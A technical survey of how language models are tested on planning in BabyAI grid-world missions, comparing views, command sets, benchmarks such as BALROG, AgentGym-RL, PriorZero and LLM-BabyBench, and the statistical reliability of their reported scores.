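Their version, the OmniBot, sees the whole grid, so it doesn't need Explore. In the red-ball mission, it can go to the key immediately.

The original solver plans paths through closed but unlocked doors and treats locked doors as walls. With its full view, the OmniBot can also plan paths through locked doors, because it can locate the matching key and go straight to it.

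The other important change is to the starting stack. The OmniBot can start with a direct translation of the instruction, as usual, or with any list of subgoals that a tester supplies. When given a list, it follows it and pushes further subgoals when its rules require them. Given only "GoNextTo ball, Pickup" for the red-ball mission, it adds the six steps for the door and the key. If the list already contains all eight subgoals, it adds none.

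The OmniBot can add missing subgoals, but it still has to carry out the ones on the list, including bad ones. When Malek and his co-authors reran 399 model-written lists for their longest missions, two left the program in a state it couldn't recover from, and it stopped with an error.

The OmniBot starts from the instruction and completes every mission in LLM-BabyBench, which excludes the levels that can generate impossible missions. A model's failure on one of these missions therefore can't be explained by the mission being impossible.

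A solver can complete every episode without always taking the shortest route. Younis labels the original solver's play optimal in *optimal v0*, a public set of 1,000 recorded episodes of that solver on the Open level. Malek and colleagues more cautiously call the OmniBot near-optimal, and a model's plan is occasionally shorter than the OmniBot's.

The original solver's rules suggest two reasons why it can take more actions than necessary. Its path search counts cells, with only a slight preference for going straight, so it can choose a route with unnecessary turns. It also deals with obstacles one at a time. If a grey box is right in front of the locked door in the red-ball mission, the best plan is to move the box before fetching the key. The solver sends the agent for the key first, because the door is locked, and deals with the box only when the agent is standing in front of it holding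 the key. This adds at least two actions.

### Plans written in advance and plans revised on the way

Malek and colleagues reject grading a model by comparing its list of subgoals with the OmniBot solver's. One of their examples, the GoTo mission with seed 54, shows why. The agent must go to a blue key behind a closed blue door.

| | Subgoals |
|---|---|
| OmniBot at the start | GoNextTo key |
| OmniBot at the door | Open, GoNextTo key |
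| OmniBot after opening the door | GoNextTo key |
| A correct list written in advance | GoNextTo door, Open, GoNextTo key |

The model's list of subgoals and the OmniBot's stack are both right, but they never match. A tester who compared the list with the OmniBot's starting stack would count two of the model's three subgoals as mistakes. Comparing the list with every subgoal the OmniBot ever pushed would help, but GoNextTo door would still look like a mistake. The OmniBot never needs that subgoal because the agent is already at the door when the OmniBot pushes Open.

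The difference grows with the length of the mission. On the BossLevel mission with seed 81, the instruction is "open a green door, then put a yellow ball next to the red box". The OmniBot needs only six subgoals to start from, and they translate the sentence directly. Malek and his co-authors give 22 subgoals for a list that has to work without any additions. Even that list seems to be missing a Drop, because it has the agent unlock a blue door with a key and then pick up the ball, and the agent can't hold both.

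Even a complete record of everything the OmniBot did would be a poor answer key, because other plans can be as good or better. With the grey box in the way, a model that moved the box first would have a better plan than the solver's but would lose marks for not matching it.

The better test is to run the model's list of subgoals in the OmniBot and record whether the mission succeeds and how many subgoals the OmniBot had to add. Malek and colleagues compute all their scores for writing subgoals from these two results.

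Asking a model for a complete list of subgoals in advance is reasonable only if it has the full view, since it could then in principle foresee every door and obstacle. With a partial view, it would have to name a key it hasn't seen or a door it doesn't know about, so a fair test would have to let it revise the plan as it went along, as the solver does.

Listing every subgoal in advance takes more foresight on some missions than on others. Of the 320 missions that Malek and colleagues used to test subgoal lists, the OmniBot completed 177 without adding any subgoals to its translation of the instruction. It added one or two on 74 missions and three or more on 69. None of the 120 one-room missions needed additions, so all 143 missions that did took place in a nine-room maze.

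## Choosing what the model sees and how often it answers

A tester has to decide whether to show the model all of the grid or only part of it, and how often the model should answer. The model can answer once per action, with a new description of the scene each time, or once per mission, with the whole plan in a single reply. The tester should make these choices together, because whether it is fair to expect the model to plan a whole mission in advance depends on what it sees.

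### One room in two views

In the red-ball mission, the agent starts at (1, 1), facing east, with the ball behind a locked door. Its partial view could read like this, in the style of BabyAI-Text, a text version of BabyAI:

```
Your task is to: pick up the red ball.
You see a wall 3 steps forward
You see a wall 1 step left
You see a wall 3 steps right
You see a blue key 2 steps right
You see a locked blue door 3 steps forward and 1 step right
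```

A full view of the same moment uses coordinates:

```
Mission: pick up the red ball.
The grid has 9 columns (x = 0 to 8) and 5 rows (y = 0 to 4).
x increases to the east and y increases to the south.
Walls: the outer edge, and all of column x = 4 except the door.
Agent: (1, 1), facing east, carrying nothing.
Blue key: (1, 3)
Blue door: (4, 2), locked
Red ball: (6, 2)
```

The ball is missing from the partial view, so the model has to infer that it lies behind the only door.

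Relative positions also change whenever the agent turns. After "turn right", the key is 2 steps forward and the door is 1 step forward and 3 steps left, although neither has moved. The next description gives the new positions of visible objects, but the model has to work out the new positions of anything behind the agent.

Coordinates stay the same when the agent turns, but they are harder to act on, so in this one respect the partial view is easier. The phrase "2 steps right" almost states the first move. To get the same information from (1, 1) and (1, 3), the model has to subtract, remember that y increases southward and work out that south is to the agent's right.

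### What each combination tests

| View | Replies | What the model must do besides plan | What it doesn't have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial | One action per turn | Explore, remember what is out of sight, interpret relative positions | Predict where its own actions lead |
| Partial | Whole plan at once | Guess what the unseen cells contain | Adjust to new observations |
| Full | One action per turn | Find positions in a longer description and turn them into directions | Explore, or remember where objects were |
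| Full | Whole plan at once | The same, and track the agent's position, direction and load without feedback | Explore |

A model that chooses one action per turn can often succeed without planning ahead. It could walk to the blue door, fail to open it, go back for the key and still complete the mission. A success rate doesn't distinguish this from fetching the key first, so the tester also needs to count actions or set a tight step limit.

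Writing a whole plan at once requires the model to include the key from the start, but it also makes small mistakes more damaging. If a model got each action right 98% of the time, independently of the others, it would write a flawless 13-action plan about 77% of the time. For 57 actions, the scripted solver's average for reaching an object in the nine-room maze, that falls to about 32%. A model that answers after every action can usually correct a wrong turn with one or two extra steps.

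Malek and colleagues chose the full view and a single reply for LLM-BabyBench because they wanted to test planning separately from other abilities. They put every coordinate and the effect of every action in the prompt, so a model shouldn't fail because it missed an object or didn't know a rule. It can still fail because of the tracking problem, which they test separately.

With more runs, a tester can learn more by giving a model the same missions under several combinations of these choices, changing one at a time. If success rises when the model gets the full view, with one action per turn in both cases, exploration or memory was probably limiting it. If success falls when the model must write the whole plan at once, the cause is the lack of feedback or the need to plan ahead.

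Answering once per action also takes many more requests than writing a whole plan at once. With a limit of 64 actions per mission, 125 missions could take up to 8,000 requests, each repeating some of the history, while whole plans would take 125 requests, one per mission.

### BabyAI-Text and BALROG

Carta, Romac and colleagues introduced BabyAI-Text in *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They replaced the numbers that encode the agent's partial view with short English sentences, so that a language model could act in BabyAI. They then trained a version of Google's FLAN-T5 on missions, updating its weights from the reward, and it learned with far less practice than the same network without language pretraining. Like the BabyAI team before them, they were studying sample efficiency, but with a model that already knew English.

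Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) then used BabyAI-Text in *BALROG* to test models without any training. BabyAI is the one game of BALROG's six that they expected to be relatively easy. Its five types of task are going to an object, picking one up, opening a door, putting one object next to another, and picking up one object before or after going to another.

At each turn, the model reads a description with phrases such as "a key 1 step to the right and 2 steps forward", an example from Epoch AI's *BALROG* page, and replies with one action. The prompt includes up to 16 past observations, so on a long mission a model could be missing a key's position simply because the program had removed the observation that contained it. If the reply isn't a valid action, the program notifies the model and carries out a default action.

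A BabyAI mission scores 100 if completed and 0 otherwise, while three other games in the suite, Crafter, TextWorld and NetHack, give partial credit.

OpenAI's GPT-4o led the text-only results in late 2024 with 77.6%, or 97 of 125 missions. Llama 3.1 70B followed with 73.2%, and Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model, scored 8.0%. These scores do not measure long-term planning, and Paglieri and colleagues didn't intend them to. Their table of skills lists navigation and exploration for BabyAI but not long-term planning, and it gives the length of a typical mission as about ten turns.

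Some failures may also have come from the prompt. The sample prompt that Paglieri and colleagues print describes "pick up" as taking the object below the agent, when it takes the one directly ahead. It also recommends "toggle" for interacting with an object the agent wants to pick up, which would destroy the object if it were a box.

The models did particularly badly at putting objects next to each other. This may not be a fixed limit, since Fernandes and colleagues later greatly improved GPT-OSS-20B's results on this task without changing its weights.

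Paglieri and colleagues list two door states, "open" and "closed". A tester who adds missions with locks should check that the sentence templates also identify locked doors, as the example above does. Otherwise the model can only find out that a door is locked by trying to open it.

### Comparing scores between models

The main figure on Paglieri and colleagues' official leaderboard is an average over all the games in the suite, which is a poor guide to performance on BabyAI. In the original text-only results, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average, 32.6% to GPT-4o's 32.3%, but it scored almost ten points lower than GPT-4o on BabyAI.

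The number of missions also affects how precise a score is. According to Epoch AI, each model gets between 5 and 25 runs per task. With 25 runs on each of the five tasks, a score near 75% has a standard error of about 4 points. With 5 runs each, the standard error is almost 9 points, and a 95% interval would extend about 17 points in either direction.

Newer models don't necessarily score higher, because how a model answers can matter as much as its age. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that chooses from a list of options instead of writing text. Jev completed 21% of BabyAI-Text missions and often repeated actions that had already had no effect. On FrozenLake, another small grid game, it almost never moved away from the goal to avoid a hole. BabyAI missions with keys often require that kind of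 detour.

Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model, also had to choose from fixed options without writing out any reasoning. It did better than Jev in two text games but failed in similar ways on BabyAI-Text. Its result shows how well it picks actions without first reasoning in text, and it may do much better when it can think before each move.

Papers that report BabyAI scores may be using different tests. *PriorZero* (2026), which combines language models with learned models of the environment, runs BabyAI through a server called AgentGym. Like BALROG, AgentGym turns the agent's partial view into text, but it offers higher-level commands and gives continuous rewards for progress, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable.

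### Adding a picture

Paglieri and colleagues also tested seven models with a picture of the current scene added to the text. The figures are percentages of BabyAI missions completed, with standard errors.

| Model | Text only | Text and picture |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.0 ± 6.6 | 82.0 ± 5.4 |
| GPT-4o | 77.6 ± 3.7 | 62.0 ± 4.3 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 72.0 ± 6.4 | 66.0 ± 6.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58.4 ± 4.4 | 58.4 ± 4.4 |
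| GPT-4o mini | 50.4 ± 4.5 | 38.0 ± 4.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 50.0 ± 7.1 | 43.2 ± 4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 50.0 ± 7.1 | 18.0 ± 5.4 |

The text stayed in the prompt, so the models that did worse had lost no information. GPT-4o's drop of 15.6 points is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. Llama 3.2 11B's drop is clearer still. Claude's gain of 14 points is only about 1.6 times its standard error, partly because its error bars are the size expected from 50 missions rather than 125. The gain may be real, but the data are also compatible with no change. The paper's commentary on this table describes every model except Gemini 1.5 Pro as getting worse, although Claude's score rose.

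Paglieri and colleagues suggest that grid pictures differ too much from the photographs and captions these models train on, and that the training rewards describing pictures more than acting on them. All seven models date from 2024, so these results are weak evidence about whether a picture would confuse a current model.

They also don't compare text with pictures alone. A tester who wants that comparison should check what the picture includes, because MiniGrid can draw the whole grid from above. Adding that drawing to a partial text description would show the model the whole grid.

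### Keeping track of unseen cells

A model with a partial view may fail because it can't plan or because it has lost track of where things are. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tries to remove the second problem with a program that keeps a record of the room, including where objects the agent hasn't seen could still be. The model can consult this record without using up a step, but ten consultations in a row end the mission.

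In BabyAI, the record works like this:

1. The program starts a map at the agent's first cell. From "a wall 3 steps forward", it adds a wall to the map and marks the two cells in between as empty.
2. It knows that the room has 6 by 6 walkable cells but not where the agent is standing in it. Until the agent has seen two adjacent walls, the program records the target only as "unseen".
3. Once it can place the room, it gives equal odds to every cell where the target could still be. With 12 such cells left, each gets about 8%.
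4. Each new observation rules out more cells. When the agent sees the target, the program records its position.

The program also rules out every cell within two steps of the agent's starting position, on the assumption that the level generator never puts a target there. This rule may be too strict. In the sample observation printed by Kumar and colleagues, a red ball is one step ahead of the agent at the start. The ball isn't the target in that mission, but if targets can also appear that close, the record would sometimes steer the model away from the right cell.

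Kumar and colleagues used four of BALROG's five task types, leaving out door-opening because it needs a different layout. They corrected BALROG's description of "pick up" and allowed 64 actions per mission. They compared four versions of each agent:

- the model alone;
- the model with a checker that stops impossible actions before they cost a step;
- the model with the record;
- the model with both.

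Kumar and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with two ways of prompting the model to think before acting. With both aids added, every agent completed more missions and worked faster. The BabyAI results are plotted as curves of success against steps used, without percentages, so the exact gains are hard to state.

Sonnet 4.6 is the most informative case. It had nearly reached the maximum score on the study's two other text games, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, but not on BabyAI. The checker made little difference, probably because Sonnet rarely tries impossible actions. Kumar and colleagues report that the record brought substantial improvements. If so, Sonnet could plan some of the missions it had failed on its own, but it lacked information about the room. Unlike the other models' results, Sonnet's don't come from three repeated runs, so it's harder to judge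 how much of the gain is due to chance.

It is also unclear which part of the record helped. The program supplies a memory of everything the agent has seen, the odds for unseen cells, and the size of the room, which the standard prompt doesn't mention. On ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, Kumar and colleagues tested Llama and Qwen with a version that had the memory but not the odds, and the full record did better. They didn't run this comparison on BabyAI, where the odds are equal for all unseen cells and so add little beyond a list of places the agent hasn't looked. The map may therefore account for much of the gain there.

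A tester could find out by adding two versions, one that tells the model only the size of the room and one that also gives it a map of the cells seen so far.

### Prose, structured text, JSON and a planning language

A tester who chooses the full view still has to decide how to write it down. Here are the blue key and the locked door in four formats:

| Format | Example |
|---|---|
| Prose | There is a blue key at (1, 3). The way to the eastern room is a locked blue door at (4, 2). |
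| Structured text | `Key: blue, (1, 3)` / `Door: blue, (4, 2), locked` |
| JSON, a common data format | `{"type": "key", "color": "blue", "x": 1, "y": 3}` and a similar entry for the door |
| PDDL, a formal planning language | `(at blue-key c1-3) (at blue-door c4-2) (locked blue-door)` |

The first three contain the same information. JSON labels each coordinate, which should make it harder to confuse x with y, but it takes more space.

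PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language used to write problems for conventional planning programs, changes the task more. These programs can't work out from the names that cell "c1-3" is next to "c1-2", so the tester has to list which cells are neighbours and in which direction. The red-ball mission has 19 cells that the agent can occupy, including the doorway, and 26 pairs of neighbours, so it needs 52 such facts, one for each direction of travel. A language model can then look up each move instead of calculating it, but it has to read a much longer prompt.

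A PDDL problem also lists what must be true before each action and what changes afterwards. The rule for unlocking a door would name the matching key as a condition, which makes the missing step easier to find than from the instruction "pick up the red ball". But the tester can also give the same file to a planning program to check that a solution exists.

Differences between formats are often too small to trust. Suppose a model predicts where a list of actions leaves the agent with 56.8% accuracy from prose, 61.1% from structured text and 59.3% from JSON. Malek and colleagues used 320 missions for their prediction test. If each format had a separate set of that size, the 4.3-point gap between prose and structured text would have a standard error of about 3.9 points, so it could easily be chance. That gap would need about 1,000 missions per format to reach the usual 5% threshold for statistical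 significance, and the 1.8-point gap between structured text and JSON would need nearly 6,000.

Testing every format on the same missions can make the comparison much more precise. On 320 missions, a gap of 4.3 points means the model got about 14 more right with structured text than with prose. If the two formats gave different results on 60 missions, with structured text ahead by 37 to 23, the evidence would still be weak. If they differed on only 30, with structured text ahead by 22 to 8, chance would be an unlikely explanation. A tester can't distinguish these cases using only the three percentages, and so needs to keep the result of every mission in each format.

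## Choosing the commands the model may give

The red-ball mission, with its blue key and locked door, takes 13 commands if the model controls every turn and step, but four to six if it can give commands like "pick up blue key 1" and the environment does the walking. The choice of commands therefore determines how much of the planning the model has to do.

### One mission in three command sets

| Command set | Red-ball mission | What the environment does | What the model has to plan |
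|---|---|---|---|
| Primitive actions | 13 commands | Carries out one turn, step or other basic move at a time | Everything, including the route and which way to face |
| Subgoals | 8 commands | Finds a route to the chosen object or cell and turns the agent to face it | Which objects to go to and in what order, when to open the door, when to put the key down |
| Object commands | 4 to 6 commands, if one of them can put an object down | The same, and also combines walking to an object with picking it up, and opening a door with walking through it | Getting the key before the door, and putting it down before the ball |

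The eight subgoals are the ones that BabyAI's scripted solver completes on this mission. The shortest plan with object commands would be:

1. pick up blue key 1
2. toggle and go through blue door 1
3. put down the key
4. pick up red ball 1

The number after each name distinguishes identical objects. Step 3 is a single command only if the environment finds a free cell, which MiniGrid's own "drop" doesn't do. If step 2 leaves the agent one cell past the door, the ball is directly ahead, so the model has to turn the agent before dropping the key, for a total of five commands. If step 2 leaves the agent in the doorway, the model also has to move it forward, for a total of six, because a key dropped from the doorway would block the only way to the ball.

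A model has fewer chances to make a mistake in a shorter plan. If it gets each command right 98% of the time, as before, its chance of producing a flawless plan rises from 77% with 13 primitive actions to 85% with eight subgoals and 92% with four object commands. A higher score with object commands is therefore no evidence that a model has planned better.

Guessing gets easier too. Suppose the target is in view and "go to red ball 1" is one of ten available commands. A program that picked at random would complete the mission on its first turn 10% of the time. If the list stayed the same, it would succeed within 20 turns 88% of the time.

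Still, the four-command plan keeps the two steps that the instruction doesn't mention, fetching the key and putting it down. Having the environment handle the walking helps a tester who only wants to know whether a model can find such steps, because the model can't then fail by miscounting cells. Primitive actions also test routes, but a failure could then come from a missed step or a wrong route. Running the same missions with both sets of commands would help separate the two causes.

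### The object commands of AgentGym-RL

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *AgentGym-RL*, trained open-weight language models by reinforcement learning in five kinds of environment, one of which was BabyAI. Their BabyAI prompt lists eight commands:

- **turn left**, **turn right** and **move forward**, which work like the primitive actions;
- **go to** and **pick up**, each followed by an object and its number;
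- **go through**, for an open door;
- **toggle and go through**, for a closed or locked door;
- **toggle**, for a door directly ahead.

The model gets a text description of the agent's partial view, including what the agent is carrying. The prompt also gives the rule about matching keys, so the model only has to apply it.

The model can ask for a list of the commands currently available. According to *PriorZero*, which uses the same server, the program finds the reachable objects by breadth-first search and offers between 3 and 15 commands at a time. The list also gives the model a hint, because an object that is in view but has no command is probably blocked. A model using primitive actions would have to work that out from the positions of walls and obstacles.

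These commands are older than AgentGym-RL. *AgentBoard* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of tests for language-model agents, used the same list in January 2024 and may have been the first to do so.

Even with object commands, GPT-4 completed only about 52% of the BabyAI missions in AgentBoard, and GPT-3.5 about 36%. On UnlockToUnlock, where the key to one locked door is behind another, the agent has to visit at least three rooms. GPT-4 visited one on average, so it never got past the first door.

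### Checking that the agent can put things down

The primitive actions include "drop", which is listed in the BabyAI prompt in *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026). *Intelligent Go-Explore* (2024) also uses primitive actions, allowing up to 64 of them for going to an object or picking one up and 128 for longer tasks. One of these longer tasks, putting one object next to another, always ends with a drop. The scripted solver's subgoals also include Drop.

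The object commands in Xi and colleagues' prompt don't let the agent put anything down, and *PilotRL* (2025) reuses them in its own prompt. Taken literally, these commands make the red-ball mission impossible, because the agent would reach the ball still holding the key. If the instruction were "go to the red ball", the mission would take three commands and the agent wouldn't need to put down the key.

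The environment may well accept a command that the prompt leaves out, such as one for putting an object down. UnlockToUnlock requires two keys in turn, so the agent has to put down the first before picking up the second. Missions in SynthLoc, one of the levels that Xi and colleagues used, can require putting one object next to another. OpenAI's o3 completed all five SynthLoc missions in their test, but perhaps none of them required this. Xi and colleagues print one list of available commands, but the agent in that example is carrying nothing, so a put-down command wouldn't have applied.

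A tester can find out whether a put-down command exists by typing in the commands for the red-ball mission by hand. If it exists, it should be in the prompt. If the prompt leaves it out, a model could fail only because it never requested the list of available commands while the agent was holding something.

### BabyAI scores before and after training

Xi and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 without demonstrations. The model attempted each training mission eight times, and training made the choices in its better attempts more likely. In one version, they started with a low turn limit and raised it in stages. In the BabyAI tests, the limit was 20 turns.

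They report percentages, which are consistent with 90 test missions. *PriorZero* lists 18 levels taken from their work (11 for navigation, three for picking up objects and four others), and five missions per level would give exactly the numbers below.

| Model | Navigation (55 missions) | Picking up (15) | Other (20) | All 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B before training | 34 | 6 | 7 | 47 (52.2%) |
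| Qwen2.5-3B after training | 55 | 15 | 14 | 84 (93.3%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 39 | 10 | 11 | 60 (66.7%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B after training | 55 | 14 | 14 | 83 (92.2%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, turn limit raised in stages | 55 | 14 | 18 | 87 (96.7%) |
| OpenAI o3, for comparison | 54 | 14 | 17 | 85 (94.4%) |

The gains from training are far too large to be chance, but the best model's lead over o3 is only two missions.

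It is less clear that the models learned to plan. At least six of the 11 navigation levels take place in a single room. On those levels, the command "go to red ball 1" completes the mission once the ball is in view, and it nearly copies the instruction. The models also trained on the same kinds of missions they were tested on, and Xi and colleagues name transfer to unfamiliar environments as an unsolved problem.

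Their one printed BabyAI example suggests that the training improved exploration. The agent has to find a blue box in a maze, a task that involves no keys. The untrained model goes through four doors and then wanders between rooms it has already seen until its 20 turns run out. The trained model turns back at the fourth door, returns through the rooms it came from, tries a different door and reaches the box with its 14th command.

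Twenty turns is a generous limit only because one command can carry out many primitive actions. If the model had to give primitive actions instead, the limit would leave seven turns to spare on the red-ball mission and would be far below the scripted solver's average of 57 in the maze.

*Agent-Omit* (Ning, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used the same commands with a limit of 10 turns. It used 810 missions for reinforcement learning and 90 for testing. To make models use less text, it taught them to skip unnecessary reasoning and discard old observations. Qwen3-8B improved from 60.8% to 84.4% while using about a third as many tokens.

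In this version, which allows 10 turns instead of 20, o3 scored 78.5%, 16 points lower than with 20 turns, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 81.7%, 12 points lower. The shorter limit probably explains part of the drop, but the two studies must differ in other ways too, because the untrained Qwen3-8B scored much higher with 10 turns (60.8%) than with 20 (38.9%).

### A language model that guides a learned world model

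*PriorZero*, published in May 2026, uses the same commands, but another component does most of the planning. A neural network called a world model learns to predict each command's result and how much reward will follow. Before each command, the program searches possible futures using these predictions, running 50 simulations per decision in the BabyAI tests.

The language model, Qwen2.5-7B, influences only the first step of that search. The program averages its probabilities for the available commands with the world model's own:

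starting probability = 0.5 × world model + 0.5 × language model.

In an example from a text adventure, the language model gives "west" a probability of 95% and the world model gives it 24%, so the search starts with a probability of about 60% for "west". All later steps in the search use only the world model. During training, the program alternates between updating the world model and the language model.

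The full system averaged a reward of 0.82 over the 18 BabyAI levels. UniZero, which has the same world model and search but no language model, averaged 0.79. Failed missions earn 0, and the reward for success seems to fall very little with each command, so these averages are probably close to success rates.

The 0.82 is the whole system's score, so its 0.03 lead over UniZero is a better measure of the language model's contribution. But that lead is smaller than the level-by-level results imply. On SynthLoc, the full system averaged 0.96 and UniZero 0.0, which alone should add 0.96 / 18 = 0.05 to the lead in the overall average, and UniZero was ahead on only one other level, by a small margin. The mismatch may arise because the overall curve averages three training runs and the level-by-level curves average two. With so few runs, the 0.03 is a rough estimate.

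*PriorZero* also gives two explanations for the SynthLoc result. The main text treats it as evidence that the language model helps when the agent must break a goal into subtasks. The appendix attributes it to the level's location phrases, such as "to the left of", which UniZero never learned to interpret. If the appendix is right, the language model helped by interpreting the instruction rather than by planning.

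*PriorZero* also tested the trained language model alone, and it scored about 0 on five levels where the full system reached at least 0.90. The paper concludes that these levels need the world model's planning. However, Xi and colleagues tested the same model, Qwen2.5-7B, without further training on three of the five levels, and it completed 10 of 15 missions. The scores near 0 therefore probably reflect how *PriorZero* trained the model or chose its commands, and they don't show that a language model can't plan these missions.

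Neither system learned GoToImpUnlock, the level with locked doors that the mission doesn't mention, and both stayed near 0 after about 100,000 steps of practice. This level can generate impossible missions, but probably not often enough to explain the failures. If Xi and colleagues' navigation missions included five from this level, their trained models completed all five. That is too few missions to tell why the results differ so much.

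### Trained skills in place of built-in commands

The agent can also learn skills such as walking and opening doors. Prakash, Oates and Mohsenin (2023) built an early system of this kind in MiniGrid, described in *LLM Augmented Hierarchical Agents*. They used reinforcement learning to train four skills (going to an object, picking one up, unlocking a door and opening a box), then kept those skills fixed while a separate network learned which one to use next.

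GPT-3.5 helped that network during training. Before each choice, the program asked it about every skill in turn: given the goal and the last two skills used, should the agent use this one now? The answers, yes or no, shifted the network's choices:

probability of a skill ∝ exp(network's score + λ × answer), where yes = 1 and no = 0.

Prakash and colleagues started λ at 1 and lowered it to 0 by the end of training. At first, a "yes" from GPT-3.5 multiplied the odds of choosing that skill over one that got a "no" by e, about 2.7. By the end, GPT-3.5's answers had no effect, so the finished agent no longer needed it.

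All three test tasks had locked doors. In the hardest, some of the keys were defective and the instruction named the rooms to avoid. The agent with GPT-3.5 learned faster than the same agent without it, and faster than one that received extra rewards for completing subtasks.

Two further comparisons are more informative about planning. In one, a hand-written program always chose the right skill, and in the other, GPT-3.5 made every choice by itself. Both did about as well as the finished agent, so GPT-3.5 could already order these few skills without the network's help, at least with some example answers in its prompt. None of the skills puts an object down, and the tasks end when the agent reaches its goal, so the tasks never test whether the model has the agent put down what it is carrying.

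In a more recent system from Potteiger and colleagues, ChatGPT-5 writes the agent's rules before training starts. It lists the subtasks, a test for whether each one is complete, and the primitive actions the agent may use at each stage. While walking to a door, for example, the agent can only turn or go forward, and once it is next to the door it can only turn or toggle. A logic program checks the rules and returns any errors to the model to correct. The agent then trains with these rules, gaining reward when it completes a subtask and losing some if it undoes one.

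On the hardest of five task groups, average success was at least 80%, compared with at most 70% for the baselines. ChatGPT-5 chose no commands while the agent was acting, so this score doesn't measure how well it plans individual missions. It wrote one decomposition for a group of similar tasks, and for LockedRoom the instruction already contained most of that decomposition.

### When the prompt names the current subtask

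A prompt can also supply the decomposition that a test seems to measure. *ASK in the Dark* (Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues, 2026) uses MiniGrid's DoorKey task to represent the problem of breaking a task into a sequence of steps. A small network trained by reinforcement learning controls the agent, and the program calls a language model only when the network's choice of action is uncertain.

The language model's prompt includes a line with the current subtask, such as finding and picking up the key. Once the agent has the key, the subtask becomes unlocking the door, and then reaching the goal, so the model never has to work out that it must get the key before unlocking the door. Another line, labelled "Autopilot", suggests the next action. The prompt also previews what each action would do.

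The network completed 89 of 100 test missions alone and 93 with Qwen3.5-2B's help. The program called the model on only 2% or 3% of steps, and the model changed the network's action on about 1%. Even if the model turned four failures into successes and caused no new failures, a split that one-sided would happen by chance one time in eight.

The model made a much clearer difference to a poorly trained network, raising its success rate from 30% to 54% with Qwen3.5-2B and to 65% with the larger Qwen3.5-4B. The language models evidently helped, but the prompt already specified which subtask to work on. To test decomposition, Monteiro and colleagues would have to remove the subtask line and the suggested action and see how much of the gain remained.

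*PilotRL* raises a similar problem because its system guides the model with a written global plan. If the agent succeeds, some of the credit belongs to whatever wrote the plan.

### Crediting the right component

In all of these systems, the language model is one part among several. The simplest way to find out what it contributes is to replace it and leave everything else alone:

1. **Fix the conditions.** Use the same missions, commands, turn limit and information in every run. Any training should also be the same, because a network that trained with a language model may depend on it.
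2. **Choose at random.** Pick each command with equal probability from the available ones, and repeat every mission several times. The success rate shows how much the commands and the turn limit achieve without any planning.
3. **Use a fixed rule.** For example, if there is a command for the object in the instruction, use it; otherwise go through the nearest door that the agent hasn't tried. This shows how far simple habits go. If the prompt suggests an action, add a second rule that always follows the suggestion.
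4. **Use a scripted solver.** Translate its choices into the same commands, with the same view of the grid. Its failures show which missions the commands or trained skills can't complete even with good choices, provided that the solver itself can handle them.
5. **Run the language model.** Compare it with the others mission by mission. If the system has another component that can plan, such as a world model, also test each of the two without the other.

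Suppose random choices complete 30% of missions, the fixed rule 65%, the language model 80% and the scripted solver 95%. The model closes half of the 30-point gap between the fixed rule and the solver. Its 80% would look much less impressive if the fixed rule had reached 78%. The solver probably fails the remaining 5% of missions because of faulty skills or unsuitable commands, so those failures shouldn't count against the model.

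Testing these replacements would answer some of the open questions above. Xi and colleagues don't report results for a fixed rule, though one could complete many of their one-room missions. Prakash and colleagues came closest to the full procedure by testing a scripted program, GPT-3.5 alone, and an agent with no language model.

*PriorZero* tested the world model and the language model separately, but did not test replacing the language model's probabilities with random or uniform ones. Mixing in equal probabilities for all commands would also make the search try more options, which alone might help on a level such as SynthLoc, where UniZero never succeeded. If it did, some of the gain that *PriorZero* credits to the language model's knowledge would come from wider exploration.

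## Testing simulation and route planning separately

To write a full list of primitive actions, a model has to choose a route and work out where each action leaves the agent. LLM-BabyBench tests these two abilities separately. In its Predict task, the model receives the actions and has to work out where the agent ends up. In its Plan task, the model has to write the actions that take the agent to a given destination. A third task, Decompose, requires subgoals instead.

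### Seven models, one protocol

The first version of LLM-BabyBench (2025) tested models such as GPT-4o. In a 2026 revision, Malek and colleagues tested seven newer models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.5, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. No one appears to have published LLM-BabyBench results for models as recent as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

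The model gets the full view and no examples. It replies once, in the format the prompt specifies. A program extracts the answer from the end of the reply, and a reply with no readable answer counts as a failure.

Each task has 320 missions: 20 seeds for each of 16 levels (or, for Plan, 16 grid configurations). Each model attempts every mission three times. Pass@1 is the average success rate of a single attempt, and pass@3 is the share of missions solved in at least one of the three attempts. Percentages below are pass@1 unless otherwise noted. A score based on all 320 missions has a 95% confidence interval of at most ±5.5 percentage points.

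The team left each model's reasoning at its default setting, so the models reasoned for very different lengths of time. On Plan, Kimi-K2.5 took an average of four to five minutes per reply, while the Claude models took 12 to 25 seconds and GPT-5.4 took 4 to 8 seconds. Kimi-K2.5 could also write up to 16,384 tokens, twice as many as the others. GPT-5.4 might do much better with more reasoning, but Malek and his co-authors leave that test to future work.

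### Predict: keeping track of the agent

In Predict, the prompt lists the actions that the OmniBot, the full-view version of BabyAI's solver, took on a mission. The model must correctly give both the agent's final cell and its direction. Scores ranged from 98.0% for Kimi-K2.5 to 54.9% for Llama 4 Scout.

| Model | All missions | One room | Nine rooms | One-clause instructions | Three or more clauses |
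|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 98% | 100% | 97% | 100% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92% | 100% | 88% | 95% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% | 99% | 86% | 93% | 60% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81% | 99% | 71% | 87% | 29% |
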